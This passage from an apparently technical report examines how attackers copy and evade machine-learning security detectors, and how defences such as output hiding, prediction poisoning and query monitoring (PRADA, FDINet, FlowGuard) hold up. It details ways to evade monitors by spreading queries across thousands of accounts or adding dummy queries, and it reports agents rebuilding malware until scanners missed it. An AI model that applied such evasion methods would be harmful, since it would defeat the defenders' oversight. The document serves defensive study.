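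The data most worth protecting is whatever an outsider can't collect or label independently. For a malware vendor, that includes recent files from its own customers, analysts' corrections and the harmless programs that once caused false alarms. The last group matters because exceptions made for such programs can help attackers. Cylance's exception for a popular game led Skylight's researchers to text that could disguise almost any malware. A bank's confirmed fraud cases are even harder to reproduce, because outsiders don't see most of the transactions or learn which ones were fraudulent.

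## Limiting or falsifying what the detector reveals

In 2019, Proofpoint's email filter was writing its machine-learning scores into message headers, the technical information that mail programs normally hide. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that used these scores to copy the filter's model. The simplest defence is to give out less information, and a more aggressive one is to falsify it.

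### The scores in Proofpoint's headers

According to MITRE's account of the attack, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. They chose one called mlxlogscore, which usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails. They then trained a neural network to predict it from the words in each email, ignoring their order. They searched this replica and found that words such as "calculation" and "asset" were associated with high scores, and "software" and "unsub" with low ones. They used these findings to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

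NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) is the attack's entry in the US database of software flaws. Proofpoint rated the severity as low in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). The company said that the copied score was an intermediate one not used directly to block spam, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. The attack therefore shows that attackers could use a replica to predict and improve the scores a live filter gave their emails, but not how many more malicious emails would have reached an inbox.

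Proofpoint also explained how an outsider could see the scores. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter might pass the message to the customer's mail server, which would bounce it back with the header attached. Proofpoint said customers could remove the header without making the filter less effective. Doing so would have denied the researchers the scores they trained on. But a bounce would still have shown that the message got through the filter, so a patient attacker could probably have trained a replica on bounces alone. Proofpoint's main recommendation, rejecting mail to nonexistent addresses before it reaches the mail server, also removes that clue.

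### Labels, rounding, delay and explanations

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, measured how much accuracy an attacker's replica loses when a classifier returns only labels. They attacked four image classifiers with 50,000 photographs from other collections and gave each replica its target's architecture. The best replica's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 53.33% for a classifier of 200 bird species, but only from 87.86% to 86.16% for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

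Tang and colleagues attribute the small effect on CIFAR-10 to its small number of classes. The bird classifier's full output contains 200 probabilities, many of which reflect how similar two species look. A detector with two labels has only one probability to hide, so removing it may make even less difference to a trained replica, although Tang and colleagues didn't test that case. Hiding the score is more effective against an attacker who solves for exact parameters or searches directly on the live detector.

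Rounding removes only the finer detail from a score. If a detector rounds to one decimal place, an evader whose change to a file lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.88 still sees 0.9 and can't tell that the change helped. However, the evader can make several changes at once and check whether together they move the rounded score. In Tang and colleagues' tests, rounding to one decimal place barely hindered copying, lowering the best replica's accuracy by about five percentage points on the bird images and by half a point on CIFAR-10.

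Delaying verdicts leaves them intact but makes them slower to collect. The effect depends on whether the attacker needs one answer before choosing the next query. An attacker using Rigaki and Garcia's 25,000-query attack could send the queries in 11 batches. If the detector accepted whole batches and held back each verdict for an hour, the attacker would wait 11 hours. With the same delay, an evader who probed the live detector and needed 1,000 verdicts one after another would wait about six weeks. A delay is therefore a better defence against direct probing than against copying, and may encourage evaders to build replicas. It is also impractical for an antivirus product that has to decide before a program runs, though an email can often wait a few minutes.

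*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making users' computers solve a puzzle before they can read each answer. The puzzle gets harder, and so takes more computing time, as the account's queries reveal more about the model. Honest users get accurate answers and mostly easy puzzles. But Tang and colleagues point out that attackers can divide their queries among several accounts to defeat any defence that keeps a tally for each user.

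Explanations can reveal much more than scores. A counterfactual explanation shows a user how the input would have had to differ to change the verdict. Suppose the earlier two-feature detector, which flags an input when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero, flags (1, 0) and reports that the nearest point on its boundary is (0, 0.5). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the step from the input to that point, (−1, 0.5), shows that the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The boundary passes through (0, 0.5), which gives the offset. The user can now reproduce every verdict after one query, and the same is true for a linear detector with any number of features.

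*From Counterfactuals to Trees* presents algorithms that use counterfactual explanations to reconstruct tree ensembles with provably perfect fidelity. A file scanner wouldn't normally return such precise explanations, but even a rough one could help an evader. The replicas in *Breaking the Black Box* needed dozens of queries per malicious file to learn which parts mattered, while a product that highlighted those parts would reveal them in one. The owner can keep detailed explanations for its own analysts, but customers may then find it harder to investigate a false alarm.

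### Poisoning the scores

Some services can't simply drop their scores, because honest customers use them to rank alerts or set their own thresholds. Prediction poisoning changes the scores so that they mislead a replica's training but still point to the right label. Write y₁ to y_k for the true probabilities of the k labels and z₁ to z_k for the ones the detector returns. The defender chooses z so that a replica trained on it will have as large a loss as possible on the true answers, while keeping to these conditions:

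|z₁ − y₁| + … + |z_k − y_k| ≤ ε

the label with the largest z is the label with the largest y

z₁ + … + z_k = 1, and no z is negative

The limit ε determines how much distortion honest users have to accept. It can't usefully exceed 2, the distance between two completely confident answers for different labels.

Tang and colleagues compared several ways of altering the probabilities a detector returns. Reverse sigmoid applies a fixed formula that lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. Gradient misdirection, which they call MAD, is based on how a replica would learn from the answer. Training moves a replica's parameters along the gradient of its loss, so MAD picks probabilities whose gradient points as far as possible from the true one. This makes each answer noticeably slower to compute.

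Unlike defenses that keep the top label, adaptive misinformation can change it. It estimates whether a query is unlike the model's normal inputs and, if so, returns an answer from a second model that gives wrong predictions. Ordinary queries should get the original model's answer, but some legitimate users receive wrong predictions by mistake.

ModelGuard comes in two versions. ModelGuard-W calculates the most misleading answer that the conditions allow, and is designed for an attacker who takes that answer at face value. ModelGuard-S is designed for an attacker who knows about the defence and will try to undo it, so it merges similar answers. For each label, it keeps an ordered list of answers it has already given. For each new query, it returns the first answer on the list that is within ε of the true answer, or adds the true answer to the list if none is close enough.

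Suppose a malware detector uses ModelGuard-S with ε at 0.2. With two labels, the distortion is twice the change in the score, so scores may move by up to 0.1. The first malicious file scores 0.93, which the detector returns unchanged. The next scores 0.88 and also gets 0.93. A file that scores 0.75 is too far from 0.93, so it starts a new entry in the list, and a later file that scores 0.80 gets 0.75. An attacker who sees 0.93 can't recover the original score, because several true scores produce the same answer. Keeping the list in order means the same file always gets the same answer, so sending it again reveals nothing new.

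The table shows the accuracy of the replicas in percent. "Plain" means the attacker believed the answers, and "best" is the most successful attack, including those that tried to undo the defence. Caltech256 is a collection of photographs in 256 classes. ε was 1 for the defences that let the user set it.

| Defence | Caltech256, plain | Caltech256, best | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
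| None | 83.00 | 83.00 | 87.32 | 87.86 |
| Rounding | 79.53 | 81.76 | 86.91 | 87.37 |
| Labels only | 72.47 | 75.81 | 83.51 | 86.16 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.92 | 82.81 | 84.86 | 86.58 |
| Gradient misdirection | 66.20 | 82.80 | 83.61 | 87.20 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 76.22 | 82.78 | 82.84 | 87.13 |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02 | 80.83 | 75.06 | 85.63 |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72 | 75.17 | 84.11 | 85.36 |

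Several defences worked well against an attacker who trusted the model's answers, but lost most of their benefit once the attacker tried to undo them. Only ModelGuard-S and label-only output remained effective on Caltech256. No defence made much difference on CIFAR-10, where the best replica's agreement with its target fell from 89.72% without a defence to 87.14% with ModelGuard-S.

The best attacks in the table are somewhat stronger than a real attacker could manage. The most damaging one looks up which true answers could have produced the returned one. To save computing time, Tang and colleagues searched only near the actual true answer, which an attacker wouldn't know. An older attack, D-DAE, doesn't rely on this information. It trains a model to recover the true answers from poisoned ones, using the attacker's own small models for training. On Caltech256 it still brought replicas to 80.76%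 against reverse sigmoid and 80.16% against gradient misdirection, so these defences are weak even against a realistic attacker who knows how they work.

The defenses also affect honest users differently. Adaptive misinformation lowered accuracy for these users from 93.70% to 92.42% on CIFAR-10. The other poisoning methods left every label intact but distorted the probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested how well customers could still recognize inputs unlike the training data from ModelGuard-S's scores. Performance stayed good for ε up to 0.75 and, in most cases, acceptable up to 1.5.

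### Detectors that return only a verdict

Poisoning that preserves the label can't protect a detector better than returning only labels, because an attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels. When there are only two labels, ModelGuard-S at the setting in the table also reveals no more than the label. Two scores on the same side of 0.5 can't differ by more than 0.5, which is within the permitted distortion, so the detector would return one number for everything it flags and another for everything it passes.

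Most antivirus products already return only a verdict, without scores. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report in *FlowGuard* that many intrusion detectors do the same, and conclude that poisoning the probabilities doesn't apply to them. Tramèr and colleagues warned in 2016 that withholding scores would still allow harmful extraction, and Rigaki and Garcia later copied antivirus products from verdicts alone. Owners should still check for scores that leak by accident, as they did through Proofpoint's headers and Cylance's detailed logs.

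Some owners can hide even the verdict. A mail filter can accept a suspicious message and then quarantine it, so the sender never learns it was caught. This works only while the attacker has no mailbox behind the same filter. An antivirus product can't hide its verdict, because the customer has to know whether a file is safe to open, and anyone can become a customer.

### Giving suspected copiers wrong verdicts

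*QUEEN* (2024) limits how many sensitive queries a classifier answers with its true probabilities. Beyond that limit, it returns probabilities designed to push a replica's training in the reverse direction. A detector that returns only verdicts could mislead a replica only by returning the opposite verdict for some queries.

Adaptive misinformation changes labels, so Tang and colleagues' results give some idea of the effect. When the attacker trained only on labels, the defense lowered the replica's accuracy from 49.10% to 27.27% on the birds and from 83.51% to 80.30% on CIFAR-10. The attacker's photographs came from a different collection than the target's training data, which made them easier to tell apart from honest queries. But someone copying a malware detector can send ordinary malware and programs, as honest customers do.

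False answers would harm honest users far more if they came from a detector. On CIFAR-10, adaptive misinformation made 1.28% more of the answers wrong. If a malware detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flagged another 1.28% of harmless files, it would raise about 14 times as many false alarms. If it instead labeled malware as harmless, a customer wrongly suspected of copying the model might run it.

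If a service gives false verdicts to customers it suspects of copying its detector, most of the people it misleads could easily be honest. Suppose it has a million customers, 100 of whom are copying the detector, and its test for suspicious behaviour catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The service would then give false verdicts to 90 copiers and about 10,000 honest customers.

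The two kinds of error also affect an evader differently. If the detector falsely flags harmless files, the replica becomes stricter than the original. The evader then has to work harder to get a file past the replica, but a file that succeeds is more likely to pass the real detector as well. False "harmless" verdicts mislead the evader more, because the replica then passes files that the original will catch, but those verdicts also let malware through.

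A defender could limit the harm of false results by giving them only through a scanning service that doesn't protect anyone's computer. A malware author who submitted a file would wrongly believe it was ready to use, and the installed product would still block it. But honest people also use scanning services to decide whether to open a file, so the service would have to be very sure that a user was a malware author before giving a false result.

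Attackers can also remove some of the errors. If the detector gives a wrong verdict at random on 20% of queries, an attacker who submits each file five times and takes the majority verdict will be wrong on about 6% of files. The defender can prevent this by always giving the same wrong answer for the same file, but the attacker can respond by submitting slightly altered versions of the file or comparing the answers that two accounts receive. A difference between the accounts would also reveal that the service suspects one of them.

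### A theoretical limit on watching queries

Defences that falsify outputs only for copiers must first identify them. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, note that these defences usually rely on the assumption that copiers' queries resemble the training data less than other users' queries do, and that identifying malicious users is difficult in practice. There is also a mathematical argument that, for some models, copiers can't be identified from their queries alone.

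The argument starts from Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, who wanted a researcher to be able to learn from experiments in public without onlookers learning anything useful. Their method hides each query by adding a mask that looks random. Suppose a model takes four bits and its answer is 1 if a certain group of those bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the answer for 1000 without asking for it:

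1. The attacker queries some random inputs, including 1010 and 1100.
2. The attacker secretly picks those two and adds them bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The result, 0110, is the mask.
3. The attacker adds the mask to 1000 and sends the result, 1110.
4. The attacker adds up the answers for 1010, 1100 and 1110 in the same way. The sum is the answer for 1000.

An onlooker could find the mask by algebra, so the real method also flips a few of its bits at random. To find the attacker's secret, the onlooker must then solve Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), a set of simple equations, some of which are wrong. Cryptographers assume that no efficient method can solve this problem when there are enough unknowns. The flipped bits also spoil some of the attacker's answers, so to learn a decision tree, the attacker combines many answers to find the patterns that contribute most to the tree's verdicts.

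In 2023, Karchmer used this method to prove a limit on defences that look for copying by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence should let honest clients use the model freely and stop anyone who is copying it. Karchmer proved that no efficient defence of this kind can do both for every decision tree of moderate size if a strong version of the LPN assumption holds. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defence works or adapt to its reactions.

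The proof depends on conditions that few real detectors meet. The attacker must be able to submit any combination of bits, and honest queries, which the masked queries imitate, must also look like random bits. A stream of random feature values would be very unusual input for a malware detector, and an attacker who has to submit working files couldn't produce one. Karchmer extended the method to features that are independent but not evenly random, though only for models that depend on a few of them. The features of real files, however, are closely related. For example, a larger file usually contains more text.

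The theorem also does not rule out defences that do more than analyse queries. A fixed limit on the number of queries can still work if honest clients need fewer than a copier does. *MISLEADER* replaces the model with a group of models trained to be accurate but hard to copy, and offers a theoretical justification for this. Unlike selective lying, this defence treats every user the same, so it does not need to identify copiers.

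Canetti and Karchmer also considered an opponent who changes the answers. The attacker mixes the masked queries with examples whose answers they already trust. The opponent can't tell the two apart, so an opponent who falsifies enough answers to spoil the copy will probably falsify some of the known ones too. A malware author could try something similar with well-known malware and common programs whose correct verdicts are not in doubt. If the detector got several of them wrong, the malware author could discard that account's verdicts and start again with a new account.

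## Recognising extraction in the stream of queries

Karchmer proved that no method of recognising copiers works for every model, but many copiers send unusual inputs that may reveal them. To detect copying, researchers have tried comparing a client's queries with one another, studying how the model processes them internally, and estimating how likely each query would be in ordinary traffic.

### Distances between one client's queries

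The distances between randomly chosen pairs of points in a large space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) expected the distances between honest queries to be distributed similarly. But many copiers make new inputs by moving earlier ones a fixed step, so the same few distances keep recurring.

PRADA handles each client separately:

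1. The classifier labels the client's new query.
2. PRADA records the distance from that query to the nearest earlier one with the same label.
3. It keeps the query for later comparisons unless this distance is unusually small, which saves memory.
4. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops the extreme ones and measures how well the rest fit a normal distribution.
5. It raises an alarm if the fit is below a threshold.

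The measure of fit is the Shapiro-Wilk statistic. With the distances sorted from d₁ to d_n and m as their mean, it is

W = (a₁d₁ + … + a_n d_n)² / [(d₁ − m)² + … + (d_n − m)²]

The constants a₁ to a_n depend on what a normally distributed sample of size n should look like, and W is 1 for a perfect fit. For three distances, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. An honest client's distances of 4, 5 and 6 give W = 2 / 2 = 1. A copier who takes two short steps and then sends a fresh input might produce distances of 1, 1 and 6, which give W = 12.5 / 16.7 = 0.75. The thresholds in the tests were between 0.87 and 0.96.

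On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. Both attackers had started with 100 natural pictures, so the alarm came soon after they began altering them. Attacks on a traffic-sign classifier were harder to detect without false alarms, because a self-driving car approaching a sign also sends a series of nearly identical pictures. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging such a client missed one of the four attacks completely. An antivirus customer who installs many versions of the same program might cause a similar problem.

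A copier who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries that make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself. One attack of 1,600 queries needed another 14,274. The real number is probably higher, because they only calculated the distances the dummy queries would need, and found it difficult to make images that produced them.

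An attacker who sends real inputs may not need dummy queries to evade detection. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, tested PRADA against two attacks that query with ordinary photographs. On traffic signs, PRADA flagged 9% of the honest batches but at most 1% of the attackers' batches.

### Distortion in the model's internal features

Yao and colleagues' method, FDINet, examines the values that a neural network computes in the layers before its output. Inputs outside the model's normal range may get an ordinary label but produce unusual values in those layers.

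For each label, the defender first picks a set of anchors, training examples that the model classifies with high confidence. When the model gives a query x the label c, FDINet compares x with the anchors for c. Its distortion at layer l, relative to anchor a_j, is

I(l, j) = ‖F_l(x) − F_l(a_j)‖

where F_l is the list of values at that layer and the bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. For CIFAR-10, 100 anchors and five layers gave 500 such numbers per query. A small neural network then judges from these numbers whether the query is suspicious. FDINet averages the verdicts over a batch of 50 or 500 queries and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

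The table shows the percentage of batches flagged for the two attacks that used real photographs. The batch size was 500, and the ranges cover both attacks.

| Task | PRADA, attackers | PRADA, honest | FDINet, attackers | FDINet, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28–39 | 36 | 90–92 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0–1 | 9 | 95–100 | 0 |
| Faces | 1–3 | 6 | 93 | 0 |
| Skin cancer | 26–28 | 1 | 80–100 | 0 |

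But FDINet had an advantage in three of the four tasks. Its small network learns from examples of suspicious inputs, and for these tasks Yao and colleagues took the examples from the same collection as the attacker's pictures, though they used different pictures. For faces, the two collections were different and FDINet still flagged 93% of the attackers' batches, so the method doesn't depend entirely on guessing the attacker's source. In every case, however, the attacker's photographs came from a different collection than the model's training data. Someone copying a malware detector can send the same files as honest customers, which may leave FDINet no difference to detect.

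FDINet also looks for clients who work together. It compares the distortion numbers of two clients and treats the pair as colluding if a statistical test finds no significant difference between their averages. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with 2 to 20 of them colluding, and report an accuracy above 91%.

That figure is hard to interpret. Twenty colluders form 190 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so if it covers all pairs, a test that flagged no one would have scored at least 96%. If it covers only colluding pairs, it doesn't count false positives. Each client also sent 50,000 queries, twice as many as Rigaki and Garcia needed for their largest attack on a malware classifier. A test of this kind could also easily flag honest customers who scan much the same software.

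### Likelihood under a model of legitimate traffic

FlowGuard checks each query before it reaches the detector, and blocks those that would be very unlikely in legitimate traffic. It does not use client identities. Schwarzer and colleagues designed it for intrusion detectors in power grids, where an intruder could use a copied detector to help disguise an attack that damages equipment.

To estimate that likelihood, the defender trains a continuous normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by moving it gradually. The movement starts at time 0, when each point comes from a simple bell-shaped distribution, and ends at time 1, when the points resemble legitimate queries. Because the movement is reversible, FlowGuard can score a query as follows:

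1. It places the query x at time 1 and runs the movement backwards to find the noise point z₀ that x would have come from.
2. It calculates how likely z₀ is under the bell-shaped distribution.
3. It corrects for how much the movement spreads neighbouring points apart, since spreading makes each region less crowded.
4. It blocks the query if the result is below a threshold τ, which the defender sets using legitimate queries held back from training.

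In symbols, the score is

log p₁(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂z)(z_t, t) dt

Here p₁ is the probability density of legitimate traffic, p₀ is the density of the noise, z_t is the point's position at time t, and f is the velocity the network has learned. The trace, written tr, adds up how fast the velocity changes along each dimension and is positive where the flow pushes points apart.

Suppose legitimate queries are single numbers and the flow doubles every noise value. The correction is log 2, or 0.69. A query of 1 comes from the noise value 0.5, which has a log density of −1.04, so its score is −1.73. A query of 8 comes from the noise value 4, which is rare and has a log density of −8.92, so its score is −9.61. With τ at −5, FlowGuard would allow the first query and block the second.

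Schwarzer and colleagues tested the idea with two data-free attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE, which train a generator to produce the queries. Each test used 200 attack queries and 200 clean ones. The attack queries came from a single client in one version and were spread over 100 clients in the other. The table gives the percentage of queries that each method flagged.

| Attack | Method | Attack queries, one client | Attack queries, 100 clients | Clean queries |
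|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | PRADA | 84.0 | 0 | 0 |
| MAZE | FDINet | 54.5 | 50.0 | 53.0 |
| MAZE | FlowGuard | 96.5 | 96.5 | 17.0 |
| DisGUIDE | PRADA | 83.3 | 0 | 0 |
| DisGUIDE | FDINet | 100 | 100 | 53.0 |
| DisGUIDE | FlowGuard | 100 | 100 | 17.0 |

PRADA's collapse is unsurprising, because each of the 100 clients sent an average of two queries, too few to judge a distribution of distances. FlowGuard did equally well in both versions because it doesn't use the client's identity. FDINet flagged about half of the clean queries, far more than in Yao and colleagues' tests, and did no better than chance against MAZE.

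Although intrusion detection motivated the work, the experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs and an image classifier, with one run per condition. Network traffic has a different structure, and Schwarzer and colleagues list tests on power-grid data as future work.

A more serious limitation for malware detectors is that every attack query in the tests came from a generator. FlowGuard works because generated pictures look different from real ones. A malware author can send real files, as Rigaki and Garcia did, and these may score no lower than an honest customer's. Even generated queries might get through if they came from a diffusion model, which can produce much more realistic pictures than MAZE, or if the attacker trained the generator to score well under a similar flow. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also cite earlier work in which generative models assigned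 some unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than their own training data, so a defender can't assume that strange inputs always score low.

### How many alarms would be real

The experiment used equal numbers of attack and clean queries, so 85% of FlowGuard's alarms for MAZE were correct. In a real service, extraction queries would be much rarer. If π is the share of queries that are part of an extraction, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

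Share of alarms that are real = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 queries are extraction queries. FlowGuard flags about 96 of them, but it also flags 17% of the 99,900 legitimate queries, or about 16,980. That is about 177 false alarms for every correct one.

To make half the alarms real, the defender would need to cut the false positive rate from 17% to about 0.1% without losing any detections. Lowering the threshold might achieve some of this. DisGUIDE's queries were almost completely separate from the clean ones, so the defender could probably have lowered the threshold a lot. With MAZE, a randomly chosen clean query outscored a randomly chosen attack query only 92% of the time, so lowering the threshold would eventually have let attack queries through.

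FlowGuard blocks the queries it flags, so at this setting about one legitimate query in six would get no verdict. An intrusion detector can't reasonably refuse to classify unusual traffic, because that traffic may be the intrusion.

Combining alarms by client would make them much more reliable. Suppose the defender acts only when FlowGuard flags at least 15 of a client's 20 queries. If errors were independent, a copier using MAZE would almost always reach that number, while only about one honest client in 50 million would. But real errors aren't independent, because a customer with unusual software would repeatedly set off false alarms. Counting by client also reintroduces the weakness FlowGuard was meant to avoid, since a copier can send two queries from each account and never reach 15.

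### Copying through thousands of accounts

Copiers of general AI models already work this way. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is a normal technique when the other model's owner agrees, but otherwise it is much the same as training a replica.

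Copiers didn't have to create all these accounts themselves. Anthropic describes commercial proxy services that resell access to AI models through large pools of accounts and replace any that the provider bans. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Later campaigns were larger. The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April and June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

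The totals can be divided by the number of accounts to show how much each one had to do.

| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba, April to June | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 in a day |
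| Moonshot, one ten-day period | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to recognise copying from the queries themselves. Anthropic says that Moonshot was secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Each account sent fewer than six requests a day on average, and the requests were genuine, so a filter that blocks unlikely inputs would probably not have stopped them.

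Anthropic found patterns in the content of some campaigns, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. But much of the evidence it cites concerns the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic traced the campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses, request metadata, and information from other firms. Anthropic's figures cover only the copying it detected and don't include any it missed.

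In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) gave their own account in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They name six companies and say that the copiers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them, and test the quality of the answers to find out whether the provider has started altering them.

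According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies tell providers to look for:

- accounts in use around the clock, with no idle periods;
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once;
- an unusual amount of automated use for the type of subscription;
- groups of accounts that behave alike;
- sudden changes in identifying details.

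The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions that send as many requests as a large company. They also recommend that providers share internet addresses, query volumes and timing patterns, because a campaign spread over several companies may look harmless to each of them. For suspected copiers, they suggest varying the answers, showing less of the model's reasoning, or silently switching the account to a weaker model.

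### Why copying a detector is harder to spot

The proxy services show that a copier can rent thousands of accounts, and copying a detector can take far fewer. If a copier sends no more than 100 queries from each account, PRADA never starts testing. At that rate, Rigaki and Garcia's attack with 4,000 queries would take 40 accounts, and the one with 25,000 would take 250. A data-free attack with 2 million queries would take 20,000 accounts, about as many as the large proxy service had.

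Most of the agencies' warning signs depend on heavy use, which copying a detector doesn't require. If the copier spread 4,000 queries across 40 accounts over a month, each account would send three or four a day, have idle periods, and never come close to a usage limit. A limit low enough to stop the copier would also stop most honest customers.

Signs that link accounts should carry over better, because they don't depend on the number or content of the queries. A vendor can look for accounts that share a payment card, an internet address or a registration pattern. However, a cluster of 40 accounts is much smaller than one of 24,000, and a copier who needs so few can realistically give each one a separate identity. Identity checks would help most if the vendor sold only to businesses. They are less practical for a free scanning service or a home antivirus product.

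Antivirus vendors already exchange malware samples, and it would make sense for them to also share information about accounts that submit the same set of files to several vendors. Some of those accounts would belong to researchers comparing products, so a match would be a reason to investigate, not proof of copying.

Altering the answers is much less suitable for a detector. A chatbot can change its style or shorten its reasoning and still give a useful reply, but a detector can alter its answer only by returning a false verdict. Moving suspected users to a weaker detector also gives them false verdicts, though less often.

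Monitoring is more promising against an evader who tests altered malware directly on a live detector without building a replica. This evader sends many versions of one file, which resemble each other far more than the varied files a copier would choose. Juuti and colleagues note that direct attacks on image classifiers usually take thousands of queries per evasion, and suggest that a record of past queries could help catch them. For malware, they propose measuring the distance between two files by adding up the differences in their features.

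### Attackers who buy the product

None of these methods works if the vendor never receives the queries. Anyone who buys an antivirus product can query it offline, as Rigaki and Garcia did, using one licence instead of a pool of accounts.

The vendor could build the monitoring into the product. Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA for this use, with the model running on a customer's device inside a trusted execution environment. They estimate that it needs 1 to 30 megabytes of memory per client in their image tests, which most computers could spare. They also expect blocking to work well in this setting, because the model has only one client, who can't spread queries over several accounts.

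That plan would work poorly for an antivirus product. If the product stopped giving verdicts after a false alarm, it would leave an honest customer unprotected. The copier can also install the product on a virtual machine, save the machine's state, send 100 queries and restore the saved state, which erases the record of those queries. To prevent this, the vendor would have to keep the record in hardware that the customer can't reset. Even then, the copier could buy a second licence and continue on another machine.

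Some attackers already routinely test their malware against security products. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether such products detected its malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it passed, and only then prepared it for use. Anthropic doesn't say where the group ran these products, but if the group used disconnected copies, the vendors would have seen none of the failed versions.

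## Detectors that still work after being copied

Vendors can't stop every determined evader from copying a detector, so they also need to consider how well it works once copied. Cryptographers routinely plan for their systems to be captured. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. This idea became Kerckhoffs's principle, that only the key has to stay secret, so the key should be small and easy to replace.

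A detector's parameters work poorly as a secret key. If someone suspects that a cipher key has leaked, they can generate a new one in seconds, and the old key reveals nothing about it. Replacing a detector's parameters means retraining it and checking that the new version doesn't raise more false alarms. Some old evasions will still work because the new version will have learned from similar files. Every verdict also reveals a little about the detector's parameters.

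Researchers have therefore looked for something else to use as the key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) explicitly follows Kerckhoffs's principle and adds a secret key to a classifier whose other details are public. It assumes that attackers can see the classifier's answers but not its internal values, and warns that even a key may not be easy to keep secret. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) also uses a key, in both training and classification, and assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and the training data. These secrecy assumptions don't hold for a product on an attacker's own computer, because the product has to contain the key.

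### Possible keys for Gmail's file classifier

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attachment and choose which malware scanner should examine it. Gmail was running Magika with the same parameters Google had published. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that changing 13 bytes was enough to disguise 90% of files in seven common formats without breaking them. In a test on Gmail, the researchers removed the extension from one malicious PDF and altered the file this way, and Gmail delivered it.

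The researchers then tested private versions of Magika, each with something different kept secret. The attacker knew the published design and could train replicas on similar data. The table shows how often the attacker made each version misidentify a file.

| What Gmail keeps secret | Attacker's success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% with 10 changed bytes |
| The random seed used in training | 35% with 10 changed bytes and one replica, and close to the full-access result with many replicas |
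| Which parts of the file Magika reads | Above 90% with a large enough set of replicas, up to 4,096 |
| A key that scrambles the file's bytes | 20% with 50 changed bytes, for an attacker with large resources |

The second row shows that keeping the parameters secret gives little protection. Retraining with a new seed changes every parameter, but an attacker who searches for changes to an input that fool many replicas at once can still fool the private model. Similarly, using a different architecture made evasion harder for an attacker with one replica, but much less so for one who trained replicas with varied designs.

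Magika normally reads 512 bytes from the start, middle and end of a file. Moving those positions helped more, but the number of sensible positions is limited. An attacker could also send test files with their contents shifted by different amounts and use Magika's outputs to narrow down the secret positions.

The last row uses part of AES, a standard encryption method. Before Magika classifies a file, the system divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and puts each block through one round of AES with a secret key. Identical blocks always produce the same output, so the network can still learn to recognise a scrambled PDF header. But an attacker without the key can't predict how changing a byte will alter the network's input. In the researchers' tests, an attacker who trained 512 replicas with other keys gained little. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses this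 defence.

This is the closest thing to a real key in any of these experiments, but it has limits. The network learns from scrambled bytes, so replacing the key means training a new network. More rounds of AES would hide more but sharply reduce accuracy. An attacker can still search directly on the live system, and changing enough bytes at random can still fool the network. The researchers suspect that the method works because file types look very different. Telling malware from harmless programs depends on subtler patterns, which scrambling might destroy.

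### Frequent retraining

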